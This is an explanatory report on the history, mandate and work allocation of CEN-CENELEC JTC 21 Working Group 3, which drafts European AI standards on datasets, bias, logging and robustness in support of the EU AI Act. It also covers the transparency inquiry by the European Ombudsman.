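# CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Working Group 3: its origins, its mandate and its place in the committee

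## How JTC 21 was created and when Working Group 3 was set up

Working Group 3, "Engineering aspects", is one of the expert groups that draft European standards for artificial intelligence (AI). It belongs to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, created in 2021. The committee set up the group in 2022, most probably between April and October.

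The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, gives the group's work legal weight. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in certain listed categories, on matters such as data quality, logging and robustness. It states these requirements in fairly general terms, without specifying which robustness tests a developer should run or how to measure accuracy. Standards are supposed to provide that detail, and JTC 21 was given the job of writing most of them.

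### CEN, CENELEC and their working groups

EU law recognises three European standards organisations. According to *Standards Analysis ICT Sector Luxembourg* (2022), a guide from Luxembourg's national standards body, ILNAS, CENELEC covers electrotechnical subjects, ETSI covers telecommunications, and CEN covers the other sectors. Their international counterparts are, respectively, the IEC, the ITU's standardisation sector and ISO.

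The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, 34 of them by ILNAS's count. Germany, for instance, is represented by DIN in CEN and by DKE in CENELEC. A software company that wants a say in a CEN standard therefore normally goes through its national standards body. ETSI, by contrast, takes organisations as direct members. CEN and CENELEC can run a joint technical committee on a subject that concerns both, such as AI.

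Two agreements tie this European work to the international level. CEN signed the Vienna Agreement with ISO in 1991. CENELEC signed a similar agreement with the IEC in Dresden in 1996, and the Frankfurt Agreement replaced it in 2016. Both follow much the same principle, that international work comes first and the Europeans write their own standard where there is no international interest in one. For AI the international partner is SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO and the IEC have run jointly since 2017. It started four years before JTC 21, and by April 2022 it had published 11 standards while JTC 21 had published none.

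A technical committee decides which documents to write, and its working groups write them. Under the February 2022 version of the CEN rules on working groups, the committee must specify exactly what the work covers and what it leaves out. If there is doubt, the convenor (the person who leads the group) must ask the committee. The committee disbands the group once it has finished its task. JTC 21 therefore sets Working Group 3's mandate, and any change to it is formally the committee's decision.

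The committee and its working groups also differ in membership. National delegations take positions in the committee, while the members of a working group are individual experts who, under the CEN rules, "act in a personal capacity". National bodies appoint most of these experts, organisations with observer status in the committee can appoint some, and the European Commission may also send representatives. The separation is imperfect because, under the same rules, experts should keep in close contact with their home country's standards body and know its position. National bodies also keep committees at home that follow the European groups. According to DIN's web page *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 3 Engineering aspects*, the German one for Working Group 3 is a joint DIN and DKE committee on artificial intelligence.

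### How a draft becomes a harmonised standard

Every standard starts as a work item, a single approved drafting project. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), the committee's work programme should specify each item's title, scope, document type, target dates and responsible working group, along with any Commission request or EU directive behind it. The document type matters because a committee can also publish technical specifications and technical reports. Both have less standing than a European Standard (EN), and a technical report only provides information.

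The committee can produce the text in three ways. It can take an existing document, such as an ISO standard, and submit it to the national members largely unchanged. It can pass the work to ISO under the Vienna Agreement. Or it can ask one of its own working groups to draft what people in the field call a "home-grown" standard.

When the committee develops its own standard, the experts first agree on a draft. CEN and CENELEC then send it to the national members for the Enquiry, when each country can comment. The working group helps resolve the comments and revises the text where necessary. The national members then hold a Formal Vote. If the draft passes, they adopt it as their own national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it, so one text replaces up to 34. In the business plan, CEN-CENELEC estimated that this process takes roughly three to five years.

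European Standards are voluntary. Most have no special legal status, but harmonised standards do. To create one, the European Commission must first formally ask the European standards organisations to write a standard in support of an EU law, under Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012. It must then publish the reference of the finished standard in the Official Journal of the EU. Around a quarter of all European Standards are made this way. The Commission's *Rolling Plan for ICT Standardisation 2022*, an annual survey of standards work that supports EU policy, treats harmonised standards as what makes the European system unique.

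In return, the manufacturer gets a presumption of conformity. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a use that the AI Act treats as high-risk. If it follows a cited harmonised standard on, say, data quality, the authorities must presume that the software meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may show compliance some other way, but then it has to make the whole case itself. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, pointed out in a 2024 brief that AI standards will give this presumption provided that their references appear in the Official Journal, so a standard that has been approved but not cited there gives none.

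### From the Focus Group to the joint committee

European standards bodies began to look at AI as a field of its own in 2018. The European Commission published its AI strategy that April and agreed a Coordinated Plan on AI with the member states in December. In the AI chapter of its Rolling Plan, the Commission dates the CEN-CENELEC Focus Group on AI to the same December. The group's co-chair, Patrick Bezombes, gives a slightly later date in his slides *AI and Cybersecurity* (2021), which describe the group as "Launched in 2019". CEN and CENELEC may have decided to create the group in late 2018 and its members may have first met in 2019, but neither source explains the difference.

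The Focus Group's job was to find out whether Europe needed a dedicated committee for AI, not to write standards. It produced a response to the Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI, which set out ideas for regulation, and a roadmap for AI standardisation, finished in September 2020. The roadmap recommended a permanent joint committee and sorted the field into seven themes. One of these was "Engineering of AI systems", about two years before a working group had "engineering" in its name.

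Bezombes's slides also indicate how the Focus Group's leadership pictured the new committee, whose working title was "AI and data". He expected most SC 42 standards to become the basis of European ones. He listed safety, ethics and sovereignty as possible subjects for separate European initiatives, and put a question mark after security. The word "data" later dropped out of the committee's name but remained in its scope.

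CEN-CENELEC announced JTC 21 in March 2021 and named two documents as the basis for it: the response to the White Paper and the German Standardization Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence. It added the Focus Group's own roadmap as a third on a later version of its AI web page. Danish Standards (DS) took on the secretariat, with Kim Skov Hilding as secretary, and Sebastian Hallensleben became chair.

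The sources give different dates for the committee's creation. CEN and CENELEC wrote in March 2021 that they "have established" it. Slides for EUROSHNET (2022), a European network of workplace safety experts, give May 2021 as the month of creation, and the Commission says the committee started its activities on 1 June 2021. These dates probably mark the decision to create the committee, its formal constitution and the start of its work.

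The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, between the committee's announcement in March and its start. CEN and CENELEC had therefore decided to create the committee before they could read the published proposal. They already knew from the White Paper that regulation was likely, and the March announcement listed support for EU legislation among the committee's tasks.

JTC 21's scope has three parts. The committee produces standards and related documents on AI "and related use of data", and advises other committees whose subjects touch on AI. It considers international standards for adoption, especially those from SC 42. It is also meant to serve European market and societal needs and "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". The scope does not name the AI Act or any other law.

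The AI Act soon dominated the committee's planning. In the business plan of 16 March 2022, CEN-CENELEC wrote that the Act's provisional timetable meant the standards had to be ready by the end of 2024. That left two years and nine months, less than the minimum the plan allows for a single European Standard. The committee was therefore considering faster options, including workshop agreements, a lighter kind of document that takes 12 to 18 months. The deadline also gave it good reason to start its drafting groups quickly.

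### Dating Working Group 3

No public document gives the exact date JTC 21 created Working Group 3. Under CEN's rules only the parent body can establish a working group, so the committee must have decided to create it, but no published record of that decision has been found. Germany's page on the group doesn't give a founding date either. The remaining option is to compare dated descriptions of the committee and see when the group first appears.

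According to the business plan, the earliest of these, JTC 21 will establish its first working groups "During 2021/22". That period had already begun by 16 March 2022, so one or two groups may have existed by then, or none. The plan also contains a framework of themes on which to build the groups, including engineering, but the framework does not fix their titles or scopes. The plan therefore shows that the committee had the engineering theme in March 2022, but not that it had set up Working Group 3.

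Luxembourg's guides, which ILNAS published in two editions in 2022, are more precise. Version 10.0, from April, lists only two groups under JTC 21: Working Group 1, a strategic advisory group, and Working Group 2, "Operational aspects". Version 11.0, ILNAS's *Standards Analysis ICT Sector Luxembourg* (2022), from November, adds Working Group 3, "Engineering aspects", and Working Group 4, "Foundational and societal aspects". The EUROSHNET slides of 20 October 2022 mention "Four Working Groups" without naming them. These are almost certainly the four that ILNAS listed a few weeks later, so Working Group 3 was probably set up between April and 20 October 2022. ILNAS's data sheet *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the following summer, lists the same four groups.

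| Date | Source | Working groups in JTC 21 | Projects | Published standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | ILNAS | WG 1 and WG 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 October 2022 | EUROSHNET | Four, without titles | Not given | Not given |
| November 2022 | ILNAS | WG 1 to WG 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 12 July 2023 | ILNAS | WG 1 to WG 4 | 15 | 2 |

JTC 21 therefore probably set up Working Group 3 between April and 20 October 2022. The October limit is firm, but the April one depends on ILNAS having had up-to-date information when it compiled the April guide. It probably did, since ILNAS is a member of CEN and CENELEC, had six delegates registered for JTC 21 at the time, and linked to the committee's official page in its entry. However, a guide of that size takes a while to compile, so it could have missed a group created in March. The project counts fit a date after April, because the committee went from no projects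 to seven over the same months and would have needed people to draft them.

The Commission's chapter on AI also mentions four established groups, but it is little help in dating them. The chapter is undated, and it describes the Commission's formal request for AI standards partly as still to come "in the course of 2022" and partly as already issued that year.

The Commission adopted that request, known as M/593, on 22 May 2023. Working Group 3 was by then at least seven months old, so JTC 21 had chosen "engineering aspects" as a field of work before it had an official list of standards to deliver. The committee did have a fair idea of what the list would include, because it had been in talks with the Commission since before the business plan, and the Commission had already published the areas where it expected to need standards, including data quality, record keeping, accuracy and robustness.

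## What Working Group 3 covers and what the other groups cover

Working Group 3's official remit, published on DIN's page for the group, is a single sentence: "This WG deals with technical aspects of engineering for AI".

Almost any technical standard for AI would fit that description. Testing a model for errors and protecting it against attack are both engineering, and the description doesn't show which belongs to Working Group 3. iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2*, a page in a commercial catalogue of standards, describes Working Group 2's remit just as briefly, as "operational aspects of AI". Under CEN's rules, JTC 21 should have more exact wording in its internal papers, but no public copy has turned up. The best guide to Working Group 3's mandate is therefore the work the committee gave it.

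### Engineering in the 2022 framework

The business plan of March 2022 dates from before JTC 21 had most of its working groups. It includes a diagram with three blocks under the heading "Ethical and Societal Aspects". The first block, foundational standards, covered levels of automation and descriptions of the settings in which an AI system operates. The second was engineering. The third, conformity assessment, covered checking systems and their life after release, including maintenance, monitoring and traceability.

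Engineering was by far the largest block, with more than twenty items. Some were properties an engineer might measure, such as accuracy, robustness and interoperability. Others included data for AI, bias, privacy, security, transparency, risk management, governance and sustainability. The block also included trustworthiness, which elsewhere in the diagram describes the aim of the whole framework. A working group assigned all of these items would have covered most of what the AI Act requires of high-risk systems.

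JTC 21 never set up such a group, and the plan did not commit it to do so.

### How the groups divided the subjects

The four groups that existed by late 2022 loosely match the diagram. Working Group 2 (operational aspects) took over most of the conformity assessment block. Working Group 4 (foundational and societal aspects) combined the foundational block with the heading that stood above all three blocks. Working Group 3 kept the name "engineering" but only part of that block's contents. Working Group 1, the advisory group, has no counterpart in the diagram. This comparison is an inference from titles and project lists, as JTC 21 has not published its reasons for the division.

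The most useful project lists are in the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). A JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness writes the newsletter, and ETUC provides the group's secretariat. The first issue, from January, lists the subjects under discussion in each group, and ETUC updated the list in May. The table compares both issues with the 2022 diagram.

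| Subject | Block in the 2022 framework | Group working on it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality and governance | Engineering | WG 3 |
| Bias | Engineering | WG 3 |
| Robustness | Engineering | WG 3 |
| Risk assessment and risk management | Engineering | WG 2 |
| Trustworthiness | Engineering | WG 4 |
| Sustainability and green AI | Engineering | WG 4 |
| Security | Engineering | WG 5 |
| Traceability and monitoring (as system logging) | Conformity assessment | WG 3 |
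| Conformity assessment | Conformity assessment | WG 2 |

Risk management was probably the most important subject to go to Working Group 2 instead of Working Group 3, the engineering group. According to the iTeh Standards summary of Working Group 2's draft, the provider of an AI system has to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and check that the controls work. The provider must also set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The subject may count as "operational" because these are procedures for a company to follow and cover little about how to build a model. Working Group 2 may also have been the only drafting group available, since it already existed in April 2022, when Working Group 3 probably did not. No public document shows when the committee assigned the subject.

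Trustworthiness was one item among many in the diagram's engineering block. It moved to Working Group 4, which turned it into a framework standard that JTC 21 later divided. In May 2024, ETUC expected every other standard to refer to this framework. Working Group 4 also took on ethics, including the skills that professional AI ethicists need, and the protection of fundamental rights. Security went to Working Group 5, which JTC 21 created in November 2023.

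Logging moved in the opposite direction, to Working Group 3. Automatic records of what a system does are a way to achieve traceability, which the diagram placed under conformity assessment. Still, assigning the project to Working Group 3 makes some sense, because developers have to build logging into the software.

The newsletter's lists are incomplete. Neither issue lists transparency, privacy or accuracy as a Working Group 3 project, but that is weak evidence that the group had no part in them. ETUC explained in the May issue that it covered only standards where it expected societal groups to take part, and that many others were "purely technical". Working Group 3 is the group most likely to handle those. The newsletter is also not an official statement of the committee's position, although members of the task group review it.

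The groups' subjects also overlap. Working Group 2's published report on conformity assessment covers the difficulties AI raises in assessing data quality and engineering processes, which both sound like Working Group 3 subjects. Working Group 1 hosts a "Technical Coherence Forum" for discussions across the groups. It has also drafted a technical report on how the standards for the AI Act fit together, which the Commission had reviewed by February 2026, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). There was a practical need for this work. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman that the interplay between the standards was one of the main problems its officials found when they reviewed all the draft harmonised standards in February 2025.

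### The documents listed under Working Group 3

iTeh Standards lists seven documents under Working Group 3. Six are international texts from ISO and the IEC that JTC 21 has adopted or is in the process of adopting. The seventh is European.

Three of the international texts belong to the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for analytics and machine learning, and the catalogue lists all three as drafts. One introduces the series, with concepts and examples. Another contains a data quality model, which is a set of characteristics for judging data, along with measures for them and guidance on reporting the results. For example, completeness is a characteristic, and the share of records with no missing fields is one possible measure of it. The third describes how an organisation can maintain data quality from acquisition to use, with separate guidance for different kinds of machine learning. Much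 of the guidance for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, concerns the labelling.

The data life cycle framework is the only one of the seven that the catalogue lists as a full standard. Its 18 pages define the stages of data processing in an AI system, from acquisition to decommissioning, and identify what to do at each one. Like the 5259 text on process, it doesn't prescribe particular tools or platforms.

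The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes techniques for reducing unwanted bias throughout the life of a system. It covers only classification, such as sorting job applicants into suitable and unsuitable, and regression, which means predicting a number, such as a likely salary. Software that writes a free-text assessment of each applicant would fall outside that scope. SC 42 also worked on the specification in its own Working Group 3, which deals with trustworthiness and is separate from the JTC 21 group of the same number.

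The last of the international texts is a technical report on the robustness of neural networks. A network is robust if it still performs well when conditions change, for example when a camera image is slightly blurred. The report gives background on existing ways to assess robustness. Like any technical report, it cannot require developers to use any of them or reach a particular score.

The European document is CEN-CENELEC's technical report CEN/CLC/TR 18115, *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*. CEN approved it on 30 September 2024 and published it that November. The 64-page report connects international standards on data with EU law, including the General Data Protection Regulation, the Data Act, and Articles 10 (data) and 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) of the AI Act. One diagram links the quality characteristics in ISO standards to the wording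 of the AI Act to show which requirements Europe still had to harmonise. The report also describes practical cases, such as Spain's Data Office and Italian public administrations' use of a data quality model. A company cannot comply with the AI Act by following this report, but the experts who later drafted binding requirements could use it as a guide.

Five of the seven documents are about data, so Working Group 3 worked largely on data in its early years, though its title does not suggest this. The catalogue somewhat overstates the focus on data because it omits early-stage projects. In January 2024 the group was also working on system logging, guidelines for testing AI systems, and natural language processing (software that handles human language). ISO led the language project and, by May, the logging project too.

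The heavy use of international texts fits the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements. It saves time, but an international standard does not necessarily meet the requirements of an EU law. The Commission assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organisation, could cover the AI Act's article on quality management. It concluded that the standard could not, partly because the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses. ISO/IEC 42001 falls within Working Group 2's area, and the Commission has not published a similar conclusion about the 5259 series. Working Group 3 nevertheless had approval by May 2024 to write its own European standards on datasets and on bias.

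### Who leads the group and who can join

James Davenport of the University of Bath signed a set of slides dated 27 June 2025 as convenor of Working Group 3. No public record has been found of when he took the post or whether anyone held it before him. The convenor of Working Group 2 comes from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small and medium-sized companies.

Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, recommended that people who want to join take the usual route of nomination by their national standards body. He also invited people to send him papers and suggestions directly, which lets non-members contribute. He asked for more input on the governance and life cycle of datasets, and for help with measures of bias. The group was not standardising Article 10(5), which allows providers to process sensitive personal data to correct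 bias under strict conditions. Davenport explained that this was partly because the provision grants a permission rather than imposing a requirement, and partly because the committee lacked specific knowledge of the subject.

With so few specialists, individual experts can have a good deal of influence. Domenico Natale, a software engineering expert in Working Group 3, led the project on the European data governance report, which uses an adapted version of ISO/IEC 25012, an international data quality model he had edited earlier. This is a reasonable use of his expertise. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, described this kind of influence in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). He said that drafting often starts from an empty page, and that people who arrive with an existing policy can determine how the draft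 approaches its subject. He was concerned about large companies that bring their internal policies.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can read the titles and scopes of many documents, buy the published ones, and comment on a draft during the public Enquiry. JTC 21 has a website and a LinkedIn group. Its inclusiveness newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. In autumn 2024 the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published a dashboard of several dozen work items, which he called "highly unusual" for a standards committee.

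The discussions are closed. CEN and CENELEC do not publish agendas, minutes or lists of participants, and under their rules working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) directs readers who want details of a project to their national standards body. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the code of conduct for participants as a ban on revealing anyone's identity or affiliation, but the narrower passage that the Commission quotes applies to the use of information that isn't in the official minutes and allows disclosure with prior consent.

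Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, tried to work out the membership by searching mainly on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they were involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 16 per cent came from universities and think tanks, and 9 per cent from civil society. The Commission has cited a survey by the inclusiveness task group, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A few months before that survey, however, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was the majority.

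Neither figure is conclusive, because members who advertise their committee work online or answer a questionnaire may not be typical. The two counts also use different categories, and some of the survey's "independents" could be consultants. Both cover JTC 21 as a whole, so the balance of interests in Working Group 3 remains unknown.

Corporate Europe Observatory had first put its questions about secrecy to the European Commission in December 2024. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission described transparency as a key principle of standard-setting but would not release minutes to the public, citing data protection and copyright. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory formally requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission answered in August that it did not hold such documents. The request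 did not cover Working Group 3's papers, which are subject to the same confidentiality rules.

By then Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, have consultants disclose their clients, and open up minutes and working documents. It based its legal argument on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for how the standards bodies work, which she found hard to reconcile with recent case law.

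The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it has to monitor the process closely, and said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. It conceded little on access, saying that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. The Commission argued that the rulings do not extend to drafts and minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only once its reference is in the Official Journal, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules exclude people with conflicts of interest and would shut out the AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

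That last argument is convincing against a ban on conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because a company's engineer could take part and still say who employs her. Anjinho also considered the question of access open. In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

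The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable. She still encouraged the Commission to use its means to make their procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office published the request on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind the Commission, which had told her in February that the standards bodies' rules of procedure are their own internal matter.

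## The 2023 standardisation request and how its ten subjects were shared out

The European Commission adopted its request for AI standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. It gave CEN and CENELEC ten subjects to cover and a deadline of 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC had to name the bodies responsible for each standard themselves, so JTC 21 decided what Working Group 3 would get.

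### A request that came before the law

The Commission had issued a first draft of the request on 20 May 2022. According to the CEN-CENELEC text *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*, the Commission wanted the standards to be ready when the AI Act began to apply, which it then expected around the end of 2024. CEN and CENELEC set up an ad hoc group to prepare for the request. JTC 21 may therefore already have had a draft list of subjects when it created Working Group 3 in 2022.

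Another draft followed on 5 December 2022, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022). Its deadline was 31 January 2025, three months earlier than the final request's. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act, so the Commission asked for European standards and related documents, not yet for harmonised standards. It warned that it might amend the request once the Act was final. A standard finished before the Act became law could not have given anyone a presumption of conformity, because there was no law for it to support.

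The Commission adopted M/593 during JTC 21's seventh plenary meeting. Holoyad (2023), in *SR on AI*, summarised the meeting for ETSI on behalf of Germany's Federal Network Agency. His slides show that Parliament and the Council still disagreed about what counts as an AI system. Parliament also wanted high-risk systems to log their energy consumption, which would have added a requirement to the logging standard. The experts had to start work before such points were settled.

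CEN and CENELEC accepted the request. A European Commission timeline dates the acceptance to June 2023 and the adoption of a work programme to September. iTeh Standards' *M/593* confirms that the request is dated 22 May. ETUC's first newsletter gives March 2023, probably by mistake.

### The ten subjects and their working groups

In its December 2022 draft, the Commission described what it wanted on each subject. Providers, for example, should be able to declare a system's accuracy and the metrics they used. "Accuracy" meant how well the system performs its task, not just a statistical score. On human oversight, the Commission wanted some measures built into the system and others left to the user. If a system identified someone remotely by their face, at least two people might have to confirm the match before anyone acted on it.

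The Commission also set conditions for all ten subjects. The standards should contain objectively verifiable criteria and practical methods for checking compliance. They should mostly be "horizontal", meaning they apply to every kind of high-risk system, with extra rules for particular uses where the risks justified them.

JTC 21's dashboard of 31 August 2024, which ETUC attached to its September newsletter, is the best evidence of how the committee shared out the work. It lists the working group for nearly every work item and marks which subjects in M/593 the item supports. The table below shows the main documents at that date.

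| Subject in M/593 | Main documents, August 2024 | Working group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | AI risk management | WG 2 |
| 2. Datasets | Quality and governance of datasets; managing bias | WG 3 |
| 3. Record keeping | AI system logging, developed with ISO/IEC | WG 3 |
| 4. Transparency | Transparency taxonomy, developed with ISO/IEC; trustworthiness framework | WG 4 |
| 5. Human oversight | Trustworthiness framework (probably) | WG 4 |
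| 6. Accuracy | Trustworthiness framework; evaluation of language and computer vision systems | WG 4 and WG 3 |
| 7. Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks; trustworthiness framework (probably) | WG 3 and WG 4 |
| 8. Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems | WG 5 |
| 9. Quality management | Quality management system for regulatory purposes | WG 2 |
| 10. Conformity assessment | AI conformity assessment framework | WG 2 |

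JTC 21 introduced the trustworthiness framework to cover several of M/593's subjects at once, although none of them is called trustworthiness. The dashboard marks the framework in seven of eleven columns (one for each of the ten subjects and one for supporting standards such as terminology). Human oversight has no work item of its own, so the framework is the only plausible place for it.

Working Groups 3 and 4 shared the subject of accuracy. Working Group 4 concluded that its framework would cover how to set accuracy thresholds. Working Group 3 kept the methods for evaluating particular kinds of system, such as those that process language or images.

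Robustness was a harder subject. According to the dashboard, JTC 21 needed more than the technical report it had already adopted, but little more content was available because the subject was at "the frontier of research". The Commission had asked for standards that reflect the state of the art, which it defined as accepted good practice and not research that is still experimental. There may not have been enough accepted practice to standardise.

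At least one allocation changed. ETUC listed guidelines for testing AI systems under Working Group 3 in January 2024, but by March it listed them under Working Group 2, where they also appear on the dashboard. Nobody has publicly explained the move, but the dashboard groups testing with conformity assessment, which was already Working Group 2's subject.

Working Group 3 had 15 entries on the part of the dashboard that supports M/593, against eight for Working Group 2, but its documents were mostly narrower. In a presentation published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), Danish Standards, which runs the committee's secretariat, named five "foundational" standards: trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. None of these belongs to Working Group 3, which is responsible for the standards on datasets, bias and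 computer vision that would supplement them.

### A fifth working group for cybersecurity

JTC 21 added a working group for only one subject in M/593, cybersecurity. Other bodies already had experts in cybersecurity, so the Commission told CEN and CENELEC in its December 2022 draft to consult ETSI about that standard. CEN and CENELEC also had a joint committee on cybersecurity and data protection, JTC 13.

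At the May 2023 plenary, JTC 21 considered draft terms for a joint ad hoc group with JTC 13, ETSI and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Holoyad, JTC 21 would lead the group, and its convenor, vice-convenor and editors could come from JTC 21 or JTC 13. ETSI and ENISA would contribute experts. The group's proposed subjects included threat analysis, encryption tools, privacy and fundamental rights.

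ILNAS still listed only four working groups on 12 July 2023. According to ETUC, JTC 21 created Working Group 5 that November from a task group in Working Group 1. This was probably the task group planned in May, although no source connects the two, and no public record of the committee's decision has been found. CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*, slides dated 5 February 2024, lists the new group as "Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems". The group belongs to JTC 21 despite the word "joint", and ETUC described its link with JTC 13 as a liaison.

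ETSI had to reorganise before it could take part. Its group on securing AI was an Industry Specification Group, a type that ETSI's rules bar from working on Commission requests. ETSI (2023) announced on 17 October that the group would become a full technical committee. In May 2025, Hallensleben (2025) listed input from ETSI among the formal contributions to JTC 21's work.

JTC 21 could not easily have left the whole subject to JTC 13. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, pointed out that the AI Act covers some AI systems that the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, does not. Standards written for that law would therefore leave those systems out. He made the point as convenor of Working Group 3, about 18 months after the decision, so it may not have been the committee's reason at the time.

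The new group's remit was tentative. According to DIN's *Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems*, its task is to "explore ways and means" of meeting the particular needs of AI systems. The resulting standard, prEN 18282, has a more definite scope, which DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence* describes as cybersecurity specific to AI, excluding conventional cybersecurity. DIN dates the start of the project to 2 October 2024, almost a year after JTC 21 created the group and less than seven months before the deadline.

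Privacy did not remain a separate subject. According to the dashboard, it needs no harmonised standard because the General Data Protection Regulation already covers it. Working Group 5 kept only the part about attacks that extract data from an AI system.

### Why JTC 21 began to write more of its own standards

JTC 21 had expected to build largely on the work of SC 42, the international committee. M/593 made that harder because SC 42 writes for countries with different laws, while the Commission wanted standards that match the requirements of one law. The Commission's December 2022 draft allowed CEN and CENELEC to adopt international standards only if they adapted them to EU law.

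For risk management, for example, JTC 21 adopted an existing SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 23894. But that standard provides guidelines and predates the final AI Act, and ETUC reported in March 2024 that it did not cover all the Act's requirements. The committee therefore started a European standard to fill the gaps.

The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's article on quality management. JTC 21 had come too late to the standard and, according to Holoyad's slides, had no opportunity to get its changes into the text. There was also no time to add technical depth on matters such as monitoring a system after its release. By August 2024, Working Group 2 was writing a European standard instead.

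Developing a text jointly with SC 42 from the start would have avoided the problem of arriving late, but it could have meant removing European references. JTC 21 needed a new proposal without them when the two committees agreed to work together on AI-enhanced nudging (using AI to steer people's choices). Removing them matters less for nudging, which is outside M/593, than for a standard meant to support an EU law.

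In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, two of the five standards that Danish Standards later called foundational. In September ETUC gave the reason as "the specificities of the European context". This plan was already forming in May 2023, when Holoyad's slides listed both subjects as candidates for European standards because the international texts did not fit the AI Act.

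In slides from February 2024, CEN-CENELEC asked how the committee could produce solid standards in two years instead of the usual three to five. Its first answer was to adopt or adapt existing ISO and IEC work. In the same slides, it expected the standards the committee was writing itself to appear in 2026, well after the April 2025 deadline. The committee therefore knew 14 months in advance that it would probably miss the deadline for some of its most important standards.

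In the summer of 2024 JTC 21 voted to adopt the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality directly, and Working Group 3 went on developing the logging standard with the international committee SC 42. The group chose European texts for datasets and bias. ETUC had reported in March that the work on bias might run in parallel with ISO, but the August dashboard lists it as a European project.

The Commission later turned the preference into a formal condition. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) states that harmonised standards should not rely on international ones unless those are compatible with the AI Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions. The Commission still supported international cooperation, but a standard from SC 42 now had to meet this condition as well as be technically good.

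### Datasets and bias

Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Providers must also look for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take measures against them. Working Group 3 divided this article between two draft standards, prEN 18284 on datasets and prEN 18283 on bias. The dashboard lists Michael van Hartskamp as the editor of both.

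Davenport published outlines of the two drafts as they stood on 25 June 2025. The dataset draft starts with governance, including planning, then covers raw data, annotations (labels that people or software add to the data), release, maintenance and retirement. The last part covers the use of datasets in AI, especially the independence of test data. If the test examples are near-copies of the training examples, a model can score well without having learned much.

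The dataset draft refers the reader to prEN 18283 for bias and to the cybersecurity standard for data poisoning. Suppose a company trains software to rank job applicants and finds that its records favour men. This is bias if the company hired mostly men in the past, and data poisoning if someone deliberately inserted false records to mislead the model. The draft gives the same two references for annotations, because labels can also be biased or tampered with.

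According to DIN, the cybersecurity standard includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, and objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. The bias standard covers how to assess bias, how to reduce it in raw data and annotations, and how to limit the effects of any bias that remains. It is linked to the standards on risk and quality management. The dataset draft takes its terms for releasing data from the transparency standard.

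This division of subjects keeps two groups from writing different rules on the same problem. It is less convenient for a company, which may not know at first whether an odd pattern in its data comes from an attack or from its own history, and needs at least three standards to cover both. It also makes Working Group 3 dependent on other groups. For example, a reference to the cybersecurity standard is of little use until Working Group 5 has finished the relevant part.

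### Should a standards committee decide what counts as bias?

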